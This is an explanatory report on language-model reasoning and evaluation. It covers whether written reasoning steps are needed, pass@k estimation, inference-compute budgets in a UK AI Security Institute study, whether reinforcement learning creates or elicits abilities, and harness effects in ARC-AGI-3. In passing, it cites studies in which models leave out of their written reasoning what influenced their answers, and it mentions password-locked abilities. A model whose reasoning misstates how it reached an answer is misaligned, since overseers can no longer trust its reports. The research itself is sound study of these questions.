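*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on small transformers. The hardest task used the 60 ways to rearrange five objects with an even number of swaps. The network read a list of up to 128 of these rearrangements and had to give their combined effect, which is always one of the same 60, so guessing would be right 1.7% of the time.

Networks trained to write the running result after every item answered correctly every time, at every length. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Filler gives the network more positions to compute with, but it doesn't add any results that later steps can use.

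They also trained networks to answer without written steps, and gave them the correct running result at every position during training so that a lack of feedback could not explain a failure. Networks with two layers could track about 8 rearrangements, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of rearrangements a network could track, although the last figure is close to the length of the longest list in the test.

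Some of the failures had more to do with training than with depth. When the networks wrote down only every second result, or fewer, they did no better than guessing. A lack of layers can't explain this, because a four-layer network can combine far more than two rearrangements in one pass. On another task, which a fixed-depth circuit can solve, the networks without written steps scored only 25% on the longest lists.

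The same caution applies to large models. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, a version of the hardest task in words. When it could reason first, it got 62% right with four rearrangements and 29% with eight. Without reasoning, it never got more than 3%. But four steps should not be too many for a model of that size, since a four-layer network managed 30, and the open models did just as badly without reasoning on the easier kinds of list. They had probably never learned to do this in a single pass.

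He and colleagues measured how much four open models depend on their written reasoning in competition mathematics. They let each model finish reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler text, and made the model answer immediately. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar situation, since these models were trained to answer after reasoning, and nobody knows how much a single pass could achieve in principle.

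In tests with other edits to the reasoning, the models mostly seem to read off a result that they have already written down. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because one of the sentences still stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the reasoning did. Qwen3-32B got 33% of the problems on the 2024 examination right when given only the first half of its reasoning, and that half already contained the answer for 38% of the problems. The reasoning still may not be an accurate account of how the models reached the result, and He and colleagues cite studies in which models left out what had influenced their answers.

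### From prompting to training

Users of the first large models had to ask for written reasoning steps. They also put worked examples in the prompt, a technique called in-context learning that became popular with GPT-3. The results depended on which examples they chose and how they arranged them.

In *ELICIT*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024) got part of the benefit of worked examples without showing the model any when it answered. They ran prompts with 16 worked examples through a model and saved the activation at the last token. Later, when the model received a bare question, they added twice the saved activation to its own activation at one layer. A library of activations from mathematics prompts raised the mathematics score of one model, Mistral, from 2.6% to 21.3%. The model's parameters hadn't changed and the question contained no new information about how to solve it, so examples work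 at least partly by getting a model to use an ability it already has, which this report calls elicitation.

Developers now train models to write out their reasoning without being asked, so post-training has replaced much of what once took a clever prompt. Testers now focus more on how long a model may work and how many attempts it gets.

### Counting repeated attempts

The usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Estimating it by drawing k answers once is unreliable, because the result depends heavily on luck. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimator, which uses a larger number of samples n, of which c are correct:

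pass@k = E[ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. Their ratio is the chance that a random set of k contains no correct answer. E is the average over the problems in the test.

If 5 of 100 samples are correct, pass@1 is 1 − 95/100, or 5%. For ten attempts it is

1 − C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − 0.584 = 41.6%

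A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 40.1%, and the 2021 paper shows that it is consistently too low. This happens because sampling errors don't cancel out. When the true rate is 5%, one batch of 100 might contain 2 correct answers and another 8. The simple formula then gives 18.3% and 56.6%, which average 37.4%, below the true value of 40.1%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the pass@k estimator assumes independent samples from the same prompt. Attempts by a model that can see its earlier ones don't meet this assumption, so they need a different analysis.

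Models with the same average can also gain different amounts from repeated attempts. One model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test, while another always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 5%. With ten attempts per problem, the first reaches about 40% and the second stays at 5%.

Someone who receives ten answers, one of them correct, benefits only if they can tell which one it is. Picking at random brings the success rate back to the 5% of a single try. Choosing the most common answer works if the correct answer appears more often than any particular wrong one, but it fails if the correct answer appears once in twenty tries and one wrong answer appears more often. Good tests can identify a correct program and software can check some proofs, but it is often hard to tell which answer to a factual question is correct. In the experiments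 by Gekhman and colleagues, even the best method of choosing among a model's samples was right only about half as often as a perfect judge would have been. For questions like these, pass@k gives a model credit for correct answers that users can't reliably identify.

Luck also inflates the measure. Blind guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@10 of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore removed multiple-choice questions from one of its tests. It also counted a task as solvable only if the model succeeded in at least two separate runs.

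A faulty checker has a similar effect. If it accepts a fraction p of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, ten wrong answers would produce a false success about 40% of the time.

### What a larger budget buys

McFadyen and colleagues work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a June 2026 study, they examined how much scores depend on inference compute, the computation spent on running a trained model. They suspected that many published tests stop models too early, so a low score may only mean that the model reached its compute limit.

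The main experiment tested three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro involves changing real software, and FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many fields, and HealthBench uses medical conversations marked against criteria that physicians wrote. The models had programming tools only on the first three benchmarks.

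Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. A model cannot take in that much at once, so when the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. This is known as context compaction. The section after next discusses how such memory settings affect scores.

The model could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the software prompted it to refine the answer or try a different approach. The software also reported whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) in half the runs, and confirmed only that the answer had been saved in the rest. Another model ended the run if the submissions became repetitive. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

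The table gives averages over the six models. The two kinds of gain overlap, because the resubmissions use up part of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain over usual budget (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
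| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The first kind of gain is hard to compare across benchmarks because the starting budgets differ so much. The budget grew nearly eighty-fold on Humanity's Last Exam but less than doubled on SWE-Bench Pro. Gains on the two software benchmarks are small mostly because testers already allow a lot of computation there. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the budget ran out. HealthBench is the exception, since a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing.

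McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. In the first, a set of 71 hacking puzzles with a budget of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving at the limit. In the second, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a budget of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. Newer models generally got further on large budgets, mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore understate progress from one generation to the next.

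Another comparison held the total budget fixed and asked whether one long run or ten short ones would do better.

| Benchmark | One long run (pass@1, %) | Ten short runs (pass@10, %) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |

Short runs helped most on the two benchmarks without tools, where a model can finish an attempt quickly. On the others, splitting the token budget across several attempts helped only near the maximum budget, because each attempt needs millions of tokens to make meaningful progress. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

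The HealthBench figure may be too high. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Pass@10 keeps the best of ten results, so it favours errors that raise the score, and these errors don't simply average out, as McFadyen and colleagues argue they do. If the errors followed a bell curve, an answer that deserves 0.25 would pass the paper's threshold of 0.38 about 29% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass 97% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that the errors cluster by question, which would reduce the effect without removing it. The same check on Humanity's Last Exam was much more reassuring, with only one wrong answer accepted out of 2,186.

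McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a conservative lower bound because they used simple, general methods and a single harness, the software that connects a model to its task. A more elaborate search or a harness built for one benchmark might get better results from the same models. This is a reasonable claim about what the models can produce, but not about what a user would receive, because a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify the correct one. When they graded only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

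The study's FrontierMath results also come from only 12 public problems, which newer models may have seen in training. It used the same prompts for all models, so it doesn't measure how much prompt wording still affects models trained to reason.

### Search and knowledge

More computation helps a model on some tasks and not others, perhaps because some tasks are limited by search and others by knowledge. A programmer looking for a bug can guess at the cause, run the tests, and use the result to narrow the search until the bug is fixed, which the programmer can recognize. Someone who has never learned which record company released an album can't work it out by thinking longer.

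On a search task, pass@k keeps rising with more attempts, much as it does for the model with a 5% chance on every problem. A knowledge task is more like the model that always solves the same 5%, where more attempts don't help. Written reasoning can combine facts a model has, but it can't supply a missing one. McFadyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sprague and colleagues, which found that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

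The results fit this explanation only in part. Scores on FrontierMath and the hacking puzzles, where models can test their ideas, rose strongly with larger budgets, while HealthBench scores did not. McFadyen and colleagues think the models' knowledge may limit their HealthBench scores, but they also consider it possible that the grading can't detect further improvement or that their harness suits the task badly. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to explain, because it was one of the largest even though the test requires specialist knowledge and gives the model no tools.

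Feedback accounts for some of this. Resubmitting added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. On FrontierMath the gains were 7.5 and 5.3. On many of the exam questions, the models could evidently produce several candidate answers that included the right one but couldn't identify it, as with the facts about spouses and record labels that Gekhman and colleagues studied. A model that is told an answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. The tester is then supplying knowledge the model lacks, which a user who doesn't already know the answer can't do.

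Knowledge tasks can also involve searching memory. Extra reasoning could help a large model when one fact serves as a cue for another, as the sentences of Anya's biography might have done, but it would not help with a fact the model never stored. Researchers could separate these cases on HealthBench by giving the models medical reference works instead of more time to reason. If their scores rose, missing knowledge would probably have been the limit.

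## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or make existing ones reliable?

A user who generates ten answers with a model still has to work out which one is right. In reinforcement learning, software checks the model's answers during training, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics when they get a single try. Researchers disagree about whether they can also solve problems that the base model could not solve at all.

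### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because it needs tasks whose answers software can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program with tests. During training, the model generates a group of answers to a problem, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. The adjusted model then generates the next group of answers.

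If all eight answers in a group are wrong, their scores all equal the group average, so the algorithm learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get at least one right answer in 34% of groups of eight, but a model that solves it once in a million tries will do so in only about eight groups in a million. On any one problem, training can therefore reinforce only answers that the model already gives occasionally.

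Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. They look for the distribution of answers q that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here x is the problem, y is an answer drawn from q, R is the reward, and p₀ is the base model's distribution. KL measures how far q is from p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z

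where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If β is 0.2, the formula multiplies the weight of each right answer by e⁵, or about 148, before rescaling. Right answers that had a combined probability of 1% end up with 60%. An answer that had a probability of one in a billion ends up with about 1.5 in ten million, and the model will still practically never give it.

The formula treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding the model for solving one problem can therefore change its answers to another, including one it never solved during training. Most of the experimental evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on this effect.

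### Where elicitation ends

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish the two using accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling and search. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours already in the set more probable, and creation if it adds behaviours to the set. The word "practically" is needed because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so any base model would eventually write any proof with unlimited sampling.

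Some behaviours are already common, and training only has to stabilise them. Others are so rare that they appear only among many samples. Li and Liu count both cases as elicitation, even when a benchmark score jumps. A behaviour may also lie behind a barrier, meaning that it needs a long series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling doesn't reliably complete. Li and Liu argue that rewarding final answers is not enough to cross such a barrier. Training must also change how the model generates its attempts, for example by saving promising partial solutions, rewarding intermediate steps or letting the model use tools. If the base model gives a behaviour no usable probability, only new information or a different kind of learning will help.

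On this view, the name of a training method doesn't determine whether it creates an ability or elicits an existing one. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create an ability, while reinforcement learning may only amplify one. Fine-tuning that restores a password-locked ability is elicitation, because the model already shows the ability when given the password.

The criterion can't be applied until someone fixes the budget, and Li and Liu, who report no experiments, say there is no unique way to estimate accessible support. They also list optimisation among the budgets. If that included the training under study, everything the training achieved would count as accessible beforehand, so by definition training could never create an ability. The criterion therefore works only if the budget excludes that training.

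### When the base model catches up

The best-known evidence for elicitation is a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues, who compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when given a single try, but the base models caught up as the number of tries grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly makes models more likely to sample reasoning that the base model can already produce.

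*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once.

| Model | 1 try | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
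| 4 billion, trained | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| 8 billion, base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 8 billion, trained | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

A trained model that is twice as good as its base model on one try can lose that lead when both get 256 tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training that pushes success rates towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on one try rises from 5% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

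Luck may account for some of the successes that base models reach only after many tries. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because a model's wrong answers are not spread evenly over those numbers. Still, Zhang, Lu and colleagues graded only the final answer, and the smaller base model gave 9.4 different answers in 16 tries on average, compared with 8.0 for its trained version. Checking the reasoning behind the rare successes would show how many were lucky guesses.

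In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school-level word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, run at temperature zero, got wrong before training and solved afterward. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It was right 23.5% of the time on a single try, and it solved 78% of the problems within eight tries and all 29 within 64.

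For these problems, training clearly made an existing ability more reliable, since the base model already solved them almost a quarter of the time. They were therefore not a demanding test of whether training can create abilities. The sample of 29 problems is also small. If one in ten of the problems that training fixes were beyond the base model's reach, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

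Some of what looks like better reasoning after reinforcement learning is better formatting. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a reward that required the answer to be right and inside a special marker. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when they counted only right answers inside the marker, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when they counted right answers in any format.

They also used a sparse autoencoder to see which features of the activations had changed. Those that grew stronger responded to things like paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the symbols that mark off formulas. When the researchers added the directions for these features to the base model's activations, without any training, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2%. They say this recovers around 80% of the training gain, but they don't derive that number, and on strict accuracy the altered base model did slightly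 better than the trained one.

In another comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's score on the word problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly matching the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model got 61.4%. Prompting therefore produced almost all of the gain from training on the easier problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

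### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely answers likelier, a different way of sampling should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sharpening the base model's distribution. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaled the results:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a model begins its answer with either A or B. After A there is only one ending, and that complete answer has a probability of 0.4. After B there are three possible endings, and each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. With α at 4, which is the value Karan and Du used, the weights are 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for the first answer and 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 for each of the others. The first answer's probability rises from 40% to 84%.

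Lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. The first token has probability 0.4 of being A and 0.6 of being B, so applying the same power reduces the probability of A to 16%. Sharpening whole answers takes into account where a token leads, which could help in reasoning, where a plausible first step may lead only to a range of weak continuations.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated the sharpened distribution. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there, and decides whether to keep the new version. It does this ten times per block. The chance of replacing the current text y with the rewrite y′ is

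min( 1, p(y′)^α q(y | y′) / (p(y)^α q(y′ | y)) )

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. The program therefore always accepts some rewrites and accepts others only some of the time, which keeps it from getting stuck on the first good answer. On MATH-500 it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table compares this with low-temperature sampling and with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

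| Model | Method | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Sharpened answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Sharpened answers | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
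| | Reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

With the Qwen model, sharpening recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, but low temperature alone recovered two-thirds. With Phi-3.5-mini, sharpening beat reinforcement learning by a wide margin, but that margin means less than it seems because the training barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

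Sharpening uses no information about which answers are right. If a right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong one has 0.6, the same power of 4 lowers the right answer's probability to 16%, whereas training with a reward for right answers would raise it. Sharpening can match reinforcement learning only on problems where the model's most probable answers tend to be correct.

When Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried sharpening on three pairs of base and trained models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the training gain on MATH-500 and brought no consistent gain on AIME problems. Their baseline was harder to beat because their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. The sampler also handled long AIME solutions poorly. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses ended in repetition. A better sampler might improve these results, but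 so far sharpening has come close to matching reinforcement learning only on easier problems.

### Which choices training changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also looked for the positions where the trained model's output matters, using a hybrid of the smaller Qwen3 base model and its trained version. At each position, the hybrid compared the two models' most probable tokens. If they differed, it used the trained model's token; otherwise, it sampled from the base model.

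The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet it solved 18.4% of the AIME problems on a single try, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. That is 90.5% of the gain from training, with a margin of error from 77% to 109%. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 decisions per response, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

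The first borrowed token was always "Alright", the trained model's opening word. Making the base model open with it, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, which is a third of the gain from training. Most of the rest came from later choices. The trained model also writes "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's text by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5%. In 38 of the hybrid's successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The benefit evidently depends on making the right change at the right point, which none of the rules tested could do.

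These results favour elicitation in one respect, because the base model can carry out a solution once something else has made the difficult choices. However, making about 250 choices well may be a large part of being able to solve the problem. With 256 tries, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, the base model 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say their findings don't establish that training creates reasoning the base model could not have produced.

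### Problems just beyond the range of pretraining

One obstacle in all these studies is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the base models saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided it by training their own models from scratch, each with 100 million parameters. (This Yue, Xiang Yue, is not the one who led the 2025 comparison of base and trained models.)

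The training data consisted of computer-generated arithmetic stories, such as ones about the number of animals in a zoo. The researchers controlled how many operations each story required. In pretraining, the models saw problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which makes lucky guesses much less of a problem than on AIME.

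On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on a single try but never improved pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 tries. This matches what Yang Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, training on those with 11 to 14 operations always improved pass@128, by up to 42%. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved.

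The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only under two conditions. First, pretraining must not have covered the task heavily, or there is nothing left to gain. Second, the training problems must be at the edge of the model's competence, so that it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. If they are too hard, the model gets no rewards to learn from. The researchers also suggest retesting the model periodically and choosing new problems, because the edge moves as the model improves. Each round would then elicit something the current model rarely does, and after enough rounds the model might solve problems that the original had almost no chance of solving.

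Another experiment tested whether skills carry over from one story setting to another. Pretraining covered the first setting thoroughly but included the second only in very short problems. Reinforcement learning then used both equally. The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting when it made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but at 1% they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore needed some pretraining exposure to the setting, though a small amount was enough.

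This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities, because the researchers controlled everything the models learned. But the models were very small and trained on only one kind of arithmetic, and the researchers measured ability using at most 128 tries.

### From reliable steps to long solutions

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of how training can make a hopeless problem solvable without ever rewarding a solution to it. If a problem takes M steps and errors are independent, the chance of solving it is the product of the chances of getting each step right:

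P(solution) ≈ P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step M)

A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training on single steps raises each chance to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

They tested this with four made-up systems of calculation. In one, each element is a group of three letters that stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and combining two groups means adding them letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 problems with one operation each, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterward, and the average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. For most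 models, multiplying the success rates of the separate steps predicted the success rate on the whole problem fairly well.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but their own numerical example is less clear-cut. With a 0.24% chance per try, a model has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 91% chance in 1,000, so anyone willing to draw 1,000 samples would call the training elicitation. The case for a new capability is much stronger for longer problems. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would need about five billion tries on average to complete 100 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 37% of tries. Making each step more reliable is elicitation, but on a long enough problem it has the same effect as creating a new ability under any realistic sampling budget.

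The experiment leaves some doubt about what the models learned. The notation was unfamiliar, and the average reward started near zero even on single steps, so some early failures may have come from misreading the notation or the required answer format. Du and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from format alone.

Training also made Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single steps they had previously mastered, though this mostly did not happen with Qwen models. The algorithm maximises average reward over all problems, so training can weaken a few skills if the others improve by more.

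### A model that searches for information

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether the answer changes when a model can use a tool. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director takes two searches, one for the director's name and one for that person's nationality. If the model knows neither fact and may search only once, more tries will not help. The researchers therefore measured pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k tries with at most T rounds of searching per try.

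One version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions by reinforcement learning, and another was trained on the same questions by imitating example searches built from the dataset's notes on where to find each answer. The table shows the number of problems out of 100 that each version solved at least once in 64 tries, with up to five searches for the second and third kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
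|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.5% with one try, against 36.3% for the original, but was four points ahead with 64 tries. Yang Yue and colleagues had found the reverse: the trained version led with few tries, but the lead disappeared with more. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what an agent can do.

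The numbers are too small to support that. The trained version solved five problems that the original never solved, and it failed one that the original had solved. If each of those six were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. The mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with the training, give an idea of the noise, since the trained version gained three and lost three. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning works better than imitation, because it solved nine dependent-search problems that imitation didn't, and imitation solved only one that it didn't. But a model can beat the imitator without going beyond what the original model could do.

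Zhai and colleagues' analysis of the cause also points towards elicitation. They found that reinforcement learning shifted probability towards search strategies that the original model already used, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". Both the original and trained versions stopped improving after two rounds of searches. The trained version seems to have learned mostly to make better use of the text it found. Imitation instead narrowed the model's behaviour to about 15 different sequences of searches per problem, compared with 40 for the original and 46 after reinforcement learning.

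Expansion could also practically never occur under their formal definition, which requires a problem that the original model could not solve in any number of tries. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so enough tries would eventually produce a correct one. Their experiments instead measured success within 64 tries, and that result depends on the number of tries allowed.

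### How far the results agree

Differences in the tasks explain much of the conflict. School-level word problems were well within the base model's ability, and reinforcement learning made its successes more reliable and its answers tidier. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found the same on arithmetic that pretraining had covered. The gains in pass@128 came on problems that were longer than those in pretraining or used notation the models had never seen.

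The length of training matters too. In Du and colleagues' first experiment, progress seemed to stop early, but only because the training schedule kept shrinking the adjustments to the model. When they trained for another 2,000 steps with adjustments of a constant size, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest gain in reasoning, but it might still be elicitation of existing abilities, since they measured it on single answers. They also cite *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves.

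Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. Wang and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues both describe a process that makes existing behaviour more probable, and they call the result a new capability. Li and Liu would call the same process elicitation unless it let the model do something it could not have done before within any reasonable budget.

The limited number of tries is a more serious problem. Zhai and colleagues stopped at 64, and the two studies with the best evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities stopped at 128. In the AIME results, the smaller trained model was still 4.6 points ahead of its base model at 128 tries, but the lead was gone at 256. If Zhang, Lu and colleagues had stopped at 128, their data would have looked like evidence that training had created a new ability. The gains on long arithmetic problems are much larger and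 might well persist with more tries, but confirming that would require more sampling.

Appealing to pretraining coverage doesn't settle the AIME case either. The base models solve some of those problems, but only rarely, so the problems seem to be at the edge of the models' competence. Reinforcement learning still brought no gain at 256 tries. Perhaps pretraining covered competition mathematics well enough to leave little room for improvement, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest for mathematics and coding in general. That explanation is hard to test without access to the pretraining data, and it could be made to fit almost any result.

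Most of this evidence comes from open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and from mathematics and puzzles. The training runs were also short. Wang and colleagues used 100 training steps, and the longest run, by Du and colleagues, added 2,000. Reinforcement learning most plausibly creates new abilities when training is long, problems get harder as the model improves, and solutions take hundreds of steps, but none of these experiments combined all three conditions. Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't sample one a few thousand times to check whether it ever finds the solutions that the trained model does.

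## How much of a score comes from the software around the model?

A model has to act many times to play a game or work on a large program. Its harness is the software that passes it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions. The model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so it can use information from earlier steps only if the harness puts that information back into its input. The same model can therefore get very different scores with different harnesses.

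### Games without instructions

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects, so players must work out the rules by acting and watching what happens. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished it.

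The score measures how few moves a player needs. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model that completes the level in a moves scores

S = (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. A game's score is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. In a game with five levels, suppose a model matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many moves on the third and fails the fourth. Its score is

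(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 25%

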